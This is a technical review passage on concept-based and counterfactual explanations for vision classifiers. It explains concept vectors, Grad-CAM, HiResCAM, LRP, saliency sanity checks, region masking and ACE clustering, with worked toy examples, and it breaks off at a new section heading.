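# Concept Discovery and Concept-Space Counterfactual Explanations for Vision Models

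## Activations, concepts and counterfactuals: what the methods work with

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A concept-space counterfactual explanation describes how much more or less of certain recognisable visual properties, such as stripes or snow, would have changed the predicted class. The methods that produce these explanations alter the numbers the network computes partway through, rather than the picture itself, and then run the rest of the network on the altered numbers. Engineers use the results to understand individual mistakes and to look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict a label in the training data but are not what the label means, such as snow for "dog".

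*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) gives a standard example. A classifier misclassifies a zebra as an African hunting dog because the stripes in the photograph are faint. The explanation gives each concept a score. A large positive score for "stripes" means that more stripes would push the prediction towards zebra, and a large negative score for "polka dots" means that fewer polka dots would too.

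### Encoder, head and activations

A neural network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A classifier can be split after any layer into two parts, an encoder g and a head h. The encoder turns the image x into that layer's output, called the activations. The head turns the activations into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The whole classifier is then f(x) = h(g(x)), and the choice of where to split it doesn't change the computation. Abid and colleagues call the two parts the "bottom" and "top" of the network. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls them a backbone and a classifier head, and writes the network as g(f(x)), where f is the backbone and g is the head.

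The form of the activations depends on the architecture. A convolutional network slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. In ResNet-18, a small, widely used convolutional network, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid for a 224 × 224 pixel input. One can read these 25,088 numbers as 512 maps of the whole image or as 49 vectors of length 512, one for each position. ResNet-18 then averages the 49 vectors into one, and a final linear layer computes the class scores from the average. Abid and colleagues split the network after the averaging, so their activations describe the image as a whole and no longer record where anything is.

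A vision transformer divides the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, or token, and then passes the tokens through layers where they exchange information. ViT-L/16, the large model with 16-pixel patches, divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid. This gives 196 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each, plus at least one extra token that has no position in the grid. A channel is one of the 1,024 coordinates, laid out over the grid. Since every token can take in information from every other, the vector at the zebra's flank may also carry information about the grass behind it. This mixing also happens in convolutional networks, to a lesser degree, because each position in a late layer draws on a wide area of the image.

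The encoder and the head are sometimes trained separately. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier's encoder is DINOv3, a general-purpose vision transformer whose weights stay frozen, and its head is a single linear layer trained for this task.

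The depth at which a network is cut affects what people can read from its activations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations at each layer of the networks of the time. Colours were easy to recognise at every depth, whereas objects and people became easier to recognise in later layers. Most concept methods therefore cut the network at a late layer.

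### Saliency maps, concepts and concept vectors

A saliency map rates each position in an image by its importance to a class score. The simplest version takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, computes a coarser map from the activations of a late layer. For the misclassified zebra, a map for "African hunting dog" might highlight the animal's flank, but a viewer would still not know whether the flank's blotchy pattern, colour or outline was responsible.

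That gap has practical consequences. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a picture of a dog for which the map explaining "Siberian husky" looks much like the map explaining "transverse flute". Kim and colleagues measured how much people learn from such maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was right, so that a network might come to rely on either the object or the words. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which they relied on. Fifty people studied saliency maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment covered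 only two saliency methods, both from 2017, but the difficulty it exposed is general, because showing which parts of an image matter doesn't explain why they matter.

A concept is a visual property that recurs across images and people can recognise, such as stripes or a yellow beak. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, stress that the data do not contain concepts explicitly. The zebra photograph, for example, has colour values for each pixel but no value for "striped".

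A concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. Much of the literature calls it a concept activation vector (CAV), a term from Kim and colleagues. They fit a linear boundary between the activations of images that show the concept and those of images that do not, then take the direction perpendicular to it. If the fit is good, activations further along the "stripes" direction belong to more strongly striped images. The set of vectors available to an explanation is its concept bank. Abid and colleagues started with 170 concepts, covering objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur, and kept the 168 that a linear classifier could recognise with at least 70% accuracy. Bender and colleagues use a ready-made bank of 6,144 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions. Because these directions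 are not chosen in advance, someone has to work out afterwards what each one means.

A concept vector can also capture other attributes that correlate with the concept it is named after. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a model that depends only on whether an animal is black or white, in a data set where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The fitted vectors for "cat" and for colour may then point in nearly the same direction, so that "cat" appears to matter even though the model uses only colour.

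### Counterfactual explanations and the trouble with pixels

A counterfactual explanation states a small change that would have made the model predict another class. The idea entered machine learning largely through *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which focused on automated decisions about people. In its example, a bank's system refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it had the applicant earned £45,000. For the zebra, a similar explanation would be "with stronger stripes, the model would have predicted zebra". Such a statement describes only the model and requires no knowledge of how the world works. In the study of causality, "counterfactual" has a different meaning, tied to an explicit causal model, so Bjøru and colleagues prefer to call these explanations contrastive.

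To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues search for an input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original input x. The search raises the weight λ until the output comes close enough to y′. With a handful of variables such as income and exam scores, this works well. With an image, x is a list of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and the search usually ends in a picture that looks exactly like the original.

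Security researchers already knew these pictures as adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny change computed to make a classifier fail. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) later gave conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent.

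Many pixel changes, each too small to see, can add up to a change in the predicted class. Suppose that, near the original image, the gap between two class scores responds to pixel value i at a rate gᵢ. Shifting every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of gᵢ, moves the gap by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. Each shift is invisible, but all 150,528 move the gap in the same direction. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews this near-linearity as one of several rival explanations for adversarial examples. Another is that adversarial changes exploit patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people do not perceive. If this is right, the noise accurately shows what the model responds to, but people cannot interpret it.

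Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples and counterfactuals are still distinct, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and need not be the closest input that is. This distinction helps little in practice. In the zebra example, noise that changes the prediction from dog to zebra produces the correct label, so the result is not an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition, but it still explains nothing.

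Wachter and colleagues attributed the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations to distance measures that spread the change over many variables, and to solutions that fall slightly outside the space of real images. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) found these reasons insufficient. Changing a single pixel is the sparsest possible change and often causes a misclassification, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images also still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, so being unreal can't be what sets them apart. Browne and Swift argued that the difference lies in what the variables mean. The redness of one pixel means nothing to people, unlike a loan applicant's income. They imagined an explanation based on a hidden neuron that responds to hubcaps, in which the network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if the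 neuron had been more active. At the time, they doubted that researchers could find such meanings reliably.

Adversarial noise in pixel-based counterfactuals has persisted as a problem through several generations of classifiers. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) still describe standard gradient-based methods as prone to it, and Bender and colleagues report that even searches guided by modern image generators often produce it.

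### What an activation edit gains and costs

An activation edit replaces the activations z = g(x) with

z′ = z + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …,

where the v's are concept vectors and the w's say how much of each concept to add or, if negative, to remove. The head then computes new class scores from z′. If the predicted class changes to the desired one, the edit has produced a flip. Abid and colleagues want three things from an edit: it should produce the desired class, keep every concept at a realistic level and touch few concepts. Their search has 168 unknowns where a pixel search has 150,528, and every unknown has a name.

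A counterfactual search that can move activations in any direction could find meaningless changes as easily as a search over pixels, because the mathematics is the same. Restricting the search to named concept vectors makes the explanation readable, but the explanation can only be as good as those vectors.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) gives an example using ResNet-18 and a picture that contains a road and a building. Replacing "road" with "building" in the activations at the relevant positions changed the prediction to an outdoor view of an apartment building, with 22% confidence. Replacing "building" with "airplane" changed it to a runway, with 57% confidence. Each replacement removed one concept and then added the other, and the removal alone never changed the predicted class.

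However, the edited activations may not correspond to any real image. Suppose a linear head scores "dog" 3 points above "zebra", and each unit of "stripes" added to z narrows the gap by half a point. Adding more than 6 units then flips the prediction. If the photographs in the data never contain more than 4 units, the explanation requires more stripes than any of them shows. A plausibility bound, which keeps each concept within the range seen in real images, rules out such explanations.

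Even when each concept's value stays within its normal range, the combination can be abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can produce a point as far as r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect the later layers, but others trigger computations that natural inputs never do, so the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

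It is hard to tell whether an edit changed the output through the model's usual mechanism or through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways, inactive on ordinary inputs, in four language models and ran 1.4 million activation edits. Two common measures of how far edited activations lie from natural ones were poor at identifying the edits that had succeeded through a planted pathway. On one of the two tasks, they did worse than chance for every model. Nobody has shown how often this happens in image classifiers, though nothing in the argument is specific to text. The risk depends on where the network is cut. A linear head has no hidden pathways to activate, since it responds to a given edit in the same way for every image. An earlier cut leaves many nonlinear layers in the head, so the full risk remains.

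### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks why a classifier labeled a zebra as a dog may want to know which part of the image the model relied on, which concept it used, or what would have changed its prediction, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not which concept the model detected there. It also can highlight only what is in the picture, which is a limitation for the zebra image because the problem there is something largely missing from it.

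Finding out which concept a model uses requires measuring how the class score responds to a concept vector, usually over many images. The most active concepts are a poor guide. In Bender and colleagues' railway images, the dominant direction in the bank was "trains", which doesn't help distinguish a freight car from a passenger car. When they ranked directions by whether editing them flipped the classifier's prediction, a view down a receding railway track ranked near the top.

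Only a counterfactual shows what would have changed the prediction, and it does so for one image at a time. A concept can contribute to a score and still be too weak to flip the prediction. If a counterfactual changes a feature, the decision depended on that feature. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, the decision may also depend on features the counterfactual leaves alone, because another counterfactual might have changed them.

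The full procedure, from a trained classifier to a repaired one, runs as follows:

1. Choose regions of the images and weight them by saliency.
2. Group the activations of those regions into concepts, by clustering or factorisation.
3. Test whether each concept is coherent and whether the class score depends on it.
4. Search for the smallest plausible set of concepts to add or remove that flips the prediction.
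5. Render the edited activations as an image, so that people can see what the edit means.
6. Use the explanations to find shortcuts, and repair the classifier.

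## Choosing image regions and weighting them by saliency

The first step turns a collection of images into vectors, one per image region, which later steps can group into concepts. It requires choosing the regions, the layer that supplies the activations, and the saliency method that determines how much each region or position counts. A mistake here affects every later step, because clustering cannot recover a property that the vectors do not contain.

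### The layer and the regions

For convolutional networks, the usual choice is the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, argued that it gives the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail, since the fully connected layers after it discard spatial information. Their saliency maps were much worse at distinguishing classes when computed from shallower layers of a ResNet.

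Transformers and convolutional networks differ in which layer gives the best concept vectors. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) compared the first, sixth and twelfth layers of the 12-layer ViT-Base using *ConEx*, a method that builds concept vectors from automatically found image segments. The sixth layer gave the best vectors on all four of their measures, and the twelfth gave the worst. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer was best by a small margin.

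The choice of layer also determines where the later edit takes place. If the concept vectors come from layer 6, the remaining six layers become the head. Because those layers are nonlinear, the risk of hidden pathways returns.

The simplest regions are the grid positions. They need no extra software, but their edges don't follow the outlines of objects in the image. Each position's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is also much larger than its own square.

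Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, which algorithms such as SLIC and Quickshift compute without training. They follow visible edges better than grid cells do. However, an algorithm that groups by colour can put a zebra's black and white stripes into separate superpixels, so no single region contains the pattern. ACE, an early method for clustering regions into concepts, relied on generic segments that belong to no particular concept.

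Segmentation models, which are trained to outline objects and their parts, produce more meaningful regions. In ConEx, the language model GPT-4o first lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "friendly expression" for a golden retriever. GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that accepts text, then searches the images of that class for each attribute and returns either a mask or nothing. Finally, ConEx keeps an attribute if it is found in at least 15% of the images and its masks overlap the outline of the whole object by at least 20% on average. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this left 3,602 concepts. Raising both thresholds to 40% left 1,022 and made the explanations less faithful, probably because this removed useful concepts. Lowering them to 5% and 10% let in noisy concepts and also made the explanations worse.

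The overlap rule makes shortcuts harder to find. Snow around a husky lies outside the dog's outline, so the rule would exclude a "snow" concept even if the classifier depended on it.

Newer segmentation models make this kind of search easier. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a model that returns masks for a text phrase, and an agent in which a language model calls this model repeatedly. The agent has a separate action for reporting that an image contains no match, which matters for concept discovery because every false mask counts as an occurrence of the concept.

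Even an accurate mask doesn't separate properties that occupy the same region. A zebra's flank, stripes and colour, for example, all share one mask. *ConceptScope* (2025) makes this criticism of HU-MCD, which clusters masks from the segmentation model SAM. HU-MCD typically finds "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes. ConceptScope's sparse autoencoder, by contrast, distinguished commercial airplanes from military aircraft.

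### Grad-CAM

Once the regions are fixed, a saliency method estimates how much each position matters for a class. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight and then adds up the weighted channels at each position.

Write Aᵏᵢⱼ for the activation of channel k at position (i, j), Z for the number of positions and y for the class score before its conversion into a probability. Raising channel k by a small amount δ at every position changes y by about δ times the sum of the derivatives ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ. Dividing that sum by Z gives the channel's weight,

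αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

which is the spatial average of the gradient. The map is then

Lᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Software enlarges the result to the size of the image and lays it over the picture.

When the head averages the activations over all positions and applies one linear layer, as in ResNet-18, the derivative is wₖ/Z at every position, where wₖ is the linear layer's weight for channel k. The Grad-CAM weight αₖ is therefore also wₖ/Z, and the map's values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Selvaraju and colleagues obtained the same result by swapping the order of the two sums, which shows that Grad-CAM extends CAM, an older method that works only for heads of this kind.

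In a toy network with four positions and two channels, one channel responds to stripes and the other to dots. If their linear weights for "zebra" are 3 and −5, dividing each by the number of positions gives channel weights of 0.75 and −1.25.

| Position | Stripes | Dots | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −3.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1.25 | 0 |

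The weighted sums add up to −1, the score for "zebra". The finished map shows only the 4 points in favour and omits the 5 against. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative positions probably belong to other classes, and their maps located objects less well without it. For a counterfactual, though, positions 3 and 4 are important because removing the dots there would raise the score. Possible remedies are to keep the signs or to compute a second map for the class the model predicted.

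Grad-CAM has a more serious problem when the head treats positions differently. Suppose a single channel has activations of 1 and 3 at two positions, where the derivatives of the score are 2 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average derivative, which is 1, so the map is (1, 3) and is brightest at the position that has no effect on the score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the channels and gives (2, 0) in this example. They proved that the two methods agree at the last convolutional layer for networks that end in global averaging and one linear layer. For networks that go straight from the last convolutional layer to one fully connected layer, only HiResCAM is guaranteed to reflect how the score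 is calculated.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested saliency maps on a network that provably ignored part of its input. They took VGG16, an older convolutional network, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting its fully connected layers to the lower part of the last feature maps. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not influence the prediction. The network still chose the right one of 1,000 classes 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% without this change. They tested it on 200 pictures with one animal in the part the network used and another of the same kind in the ignored part. About 22% of the Grad-CAM map's magnitude fell in the ignored part. Six related methods also highlighted that part, and for one of them the share exceeded half.

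HiResCAM put nothing there, but it missed pixels that do affect the score. Its map was blank over 61% of the image, because a map of the last layer can't show the influence that pixels above the blocked strip have through overlapping receptive fields. None of this is a reason to avoid Grad-CAM for a ResNet cut at its last convolutional layer, but it matters for VGG-style networks and for earlier cuts, where derivatives vary from place to place.

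### Relevance propagation and HINT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the class score itself. It starts with the score at the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, as a quantity called relevance. If input i contributes zᵢⱼ to neuron j, and all the contributions to j add up to zⱼ, then i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

A neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 4 and 2 passes back relevance of 4 and 2 to those inputs. Each neuron adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

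When contributions nearly cancel, the relevance values passed back become very large. With contributions of 1 and −0.99, the same neuron would pass back 600 and −594. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator. With ε = 0.01, the value used in ConEx, the neuron passes back 300 and −297. These values are smaller, but half of the total relevance is lost. In networks that have only ReLU nonlinearities and no constant terms, the ε-rule reduces to multiplying each input by its gradient. If propagation stops at an inner layer and the relevance is summed over channels, the result is therefore the same map as HiResCAM.

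An LRP map shows where the evidence for a model's score lies in an image, but it combines the evidence from all channels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) separated it by channel in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. At a chosen layer of the backward pass, their method (CRP) sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the ones under study, then continues backwards as usual. The resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed to the score through those channels, and its sum measures how much the channels contributed. Summing one channel's map over a superpixel gives a score for that region and channel.

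In a picture of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the head. Filtering by channel separated a red spot and black eyes on the head from a dotted pattern on the body, and showed that the dots mattered most. The "red spot" channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail feathers, which was not apparent from the ordinary map. Achtibat and colleagues named these channels by looking at example images. They chose the examples by relevance, because the images that activate a channel most strongly are not always those in which it affects the prediction. The method works best when each channel responds to a single concept.

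*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) uses saliency to decide which activation vectors are examples of a concept. It computes gradients back to the layer under study, rather than to the pixels as most gradient methods do, which gives one derivative per channel at each position. The main version averages these derivatives over several noisy copies of the image to reduce random variation, takes the length of the derivative vector at each position, and rescales the lengths to lie between 0 and 1. HINT labels positions with a value of at least 0.5 "responsible" for the concept and the rest background. It then collects vectors from both kinds of position across many images and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the responsible vectors of one concept from all other vectors.

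The method needs no hand-drawn regions, and its output is already in the space where activations are edited. But the gradient's length has no sign, so a position counts as responsible whether a change there would sharply raise or lower the class score. Because the gradient measures sensitivity, a position can also qualify even if the concept is barely active there.

The saliency method may matter less than how it is combined with the rest of the procedure. When Elisha and colleagues replaced LRP with Grad-CAM in ConEx, the scores fell only slightly.

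### From activations to a region descriptor

"Pooling" has two meanings in this work. Grad-CAM pools gradients over the whole image to get one weight for each channel. A region descriptor comes from pooling activations over the positions of one region, which gives one vector for the region. If position p has activation vector aₚ and saliency sₚ, the saliency-weighted descriptor is

d = Σₚ sₚaₚ / Σₚ sₚ.

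In the toy network, the channel weights produced saliency values of 3, 1, 0 and 0 at the four positions. Suppose all four belong to one region, with stripe and dot activations of (4, 0), (3, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 1). The saliency-weighted descriptor is [3 × (4, 0) + 1 × (3, 1)] / 4 = (3.75, 0.25), and the plain mean is (1.75, 1.25). Dots make up 6% of the total activation in the weighted descriptor and 42% in the plain mean. A clustering algorithm would probably place the weighted descriptor with other striped regions, while the plain mean would fall between stripes and dots.

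The weighted descriptor depends on both the image and the class. The same flank gives one vector when the saliency map is for "zebra" and another when it is for "African hunting dog", so descriptors from the two maps aren't directly comparable. Dividing by the total saliency also discards information about how important the region was. Saliency values of 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0 give the same descriptor as values ten times larger, and a region whose values are all zero has no descriptor. The total therefore has to be kept separately if it is to help rank regions, though ranking by the sum favours large regions and ranking by the mean favours small ones.

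### Encoding a cut-out region

There are two ways to get the activations for a region. One is to run the whole image through the encoder and keep the positions inside the region. These are the same activations that a later edit will change, but they also carry information from the surroundings. The other is to cut the region out and encode it alone, which excludes the surroundings but gives the network an input unlike its training images.

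*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) takes the second approach. It sets everything outside the segment to zero, enlarges the segment to the input size and runs it through the network. Convolutional networks often respond to the blank area itself, so a descriptor computed this way may partly reflect that area. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out small patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". When a quarter of the image was removed, most of the predictions had little to do with what remained.

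Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed layer masking to avoid this problem. The network processes the image and a mask together, and at each layer the following happens:

1. The method fills the cells just outside the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeats this until the border is as wide as the layer's filter. Filling with zeros would create a sharp artificial edge, to which many filters respond strongly.
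2. The layer processes the padded input.
3. The mask shrinks or grows to match the output. An output cell counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible.

At the final averaging step, the method divides the average by the visible fraction of the grid. If 7 of 49 cells are visible, it multiplies the average by 7. This keeps a region's small size from shrinking its vector. With this technique, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet even after losing half of its input in scattered patches.

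ConEx uses a variant that pads only at the first convolutional layer, with a border 7 pixels wide, to preserve the outlines of small parts such as beaks and eyes while including little of their surroundings.

A transformer offers another option because it can process an image with some patches missing. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the hidden patches, and the predictions stayed related to the original ones. Elisha and colleagues argue that discarding tokens disturbs the attention patterns the network learned and makes the resulting vectors unstable, so ConEx encodes the full image and averages the layer 6 tokens whose patches overlap the segment. Both positions can be right, since a disturbance can make the vector for a small part unreliable without changing the class prediction much. However, encoding the full image lets background information mix with the segment over six layers,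 and a beak smaller than a 16-pixel patch shares its token with whatever lies next to it.

### When the saliency map is wrong

A bad saliency map can turn a descriptor into evidence for the wrong concept. If the saliency values in the toy network were 0, 0, 3 and 1, the descriptor would be (0, 2.5). This vector contains only dots, but it would enter the analysis as evidence for "zebra", and no one could detect the error from the vector alone.

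Looking at a saliency map is a poor way to check whether it reflects what the classifier has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector, which does not use the classifier, produces pictures much like those of some saliency methods. The paper proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and checks whether the map changes. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained network.

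Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed nearly the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Its combination with Grad-CAM also failed. This matters for region selection because guided backpropagation is one of the five saliency methods that Wang and colleagues implemented for HINT.

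Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the values had changed completely. Someone who looked only at the size of the values would have missed this change. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that a bird similarly remains visible with LRP.

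Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found problems with the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that pure noise scores extremely well when the similarity between maps is measured with SSIM, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. Two unrelated noise maps look very different, so a noisy saliency method appears sensitive to the model. They also showed that maps can legitimately stay similar after the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the layers above can't use it, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. When they hid image regions and measured the change in the prediction, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better than plain gradients. They concluded that the randomisation test shouldn't be used to decide which of two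 methods is better. Their argument about lower layers is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation when every layer is random, because no learned features remain to explain the similarity.

Researchers still use the test, but with different measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of this criticism and compares the ranking of pixels and the local structure of the maps. The choice of measure can change whether a map passes. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a vision transformer's built-in importance map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to its original after complete randomisation, which suggests failure, but the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of content. For selecting regions, the overlap of the top patches is more useful because it measures whether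 the same regions would be chosen.

Saliency maps from larger classifiers still need checking. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models don't reliably produce maps that match the objects better.

Passing the randomisation checks is necessary but not sufficient, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Grad-CAM, for example, passed them and still highlighted the strip that VGG16 could not use. Tests that hide regions come closer to what a concept explanation needs, but their results depend on how the regions are hidden. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the highest-ranked regions, ResNet-50's predictions changed about as fast with a random ranking as with the explanation's ranking. When they dropped the tokens from a transformer instead, predictions changed clearly faster with the model's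 own explanation than with a random one.

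## Clustering region descriptors into concepts

Pooling produces thousands of unlabeled region descriptors. Clustering groups those that lie close together in activation space, and each group becomes a candidate concept. A person names the concept after looking at a sample of its regions. The concept vector is either the average of the group's descriptors or the direction that best separates them from those of other regions. Later explanations can use only these concepts, so if striped and spotted hides end up in one cluster, no counterfactual can include "more stripes".

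### K-means and the silhouette score

K-means is the simplest widely used clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm looks for K centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each descriptor to its nearest centre. It starts with K initial centres, usually randomly chosen descriptors, then alternates between assigning each descriptor to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its assigned descriptors. It stops when no descriptor changes cluster.

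In a small example, four descriptors record activations for stripes and dots: (4, 0), (3, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 4). K is 2, and the first two descriptors are the initial centres. The other two are nearer to (3, 1), so the first round leaves (4, 0) in its own cluster and groups the remaining three, whose mean is about (1.3, 2.7). Now (3, 1) is 1.4 from the first centre and 2.4 from the second, so it joins the first cluster. The centres move to (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5), and nothing changes after that. The final clusters separate the striped regions from the dotted ones.

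The silhouette score helps to choose K. For one descriptor, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A value near 1 means the descriptor fits its cluster well, 0 means it lies on the border between clusters, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster. For (4, 0), a is √2, or about 1.41. The distances to (0, 3) and (1, 4) are both 5, so b is 5 and the silhouette is (5 − 1.41)/5, or about 0.72. The other three descriptors score 0.61, 0.67 and 0.67, so the average is 0.67. With three clusters, one of the pairs has to split into two single descriptors, which score 0 by convention. The average then drops to about 0.3, so two clusters are the better choice by this measure.

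The silhouette score tends to be highest for the coarsest clear division. Suppose eight descriptors lie on a line at 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25. A person would see four pairs, but the average silhouette is 0.85 for two clusters and 0.75 for four. If the two big groups were animals and vehicles, and the pairs were properties such as stripes and spots, choosing K by silhouette would separate the kinds of object but not the properties within them.

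### ACE

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced the procedure that many later methods adapt or criticise. ACE explains one class at a time. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using the convolutional network Inception-V3:

1. Take 50 training images of the class and divide each of them three times with SLIC, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. The coarse segments tend to capture whole objects, and the finer ones parts and textures.
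2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the rest with grey, and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Run k-means on the activations with K = 25.
4. In each cluster, keep the 40 segments nearest the centre.
5. Discard weak clusters. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half of the images. It also survives if they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images.
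6. Rank the surviving clusters by TCAV, a score for how consistently a concept raises the class score.

The fourth step discards most of the segments. Fifty images with 145 segments each give about 7,250, and 25 clusters of 40 hold only 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues reason that a segment far from every centre is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to matter. Their example is a patch of grass in a single photograph of a police van, whereas asphalt appears in almost every such photograph and forms its own cluster.

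This reasoning can fail for rare shortcuts. A small watermark on 5 of the 50 images would yield about 15 segments, one per image at each scale. Even if these segments formed a perfect cluster, the fifth step would discard it, although the classifier might rely on the watermark whenever it is present.

People found the surviving clusters coherent. In one test, 30 participants tried to pick the picture that didn't belong from sets of six. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In another, participants described each concept in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. Both tests used clusters that ACE had already trimmed, so they provide little evidence about the segments it removed.

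Clustering is attractive mainly because it can find concepts nobody would have thought to test. For "basketball", the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48. They also pasted segments from each class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, so the segments were usually enough to predict these classes even without the object's normal structure.

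Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, object that SLIC segments images without using the network's representation, and that ACE therefore explains image regions rather than internal concepts. This objection applies more to the segment boundaries than to the clustering, which does use the network's activations.

### CoCoX and CX-ToM

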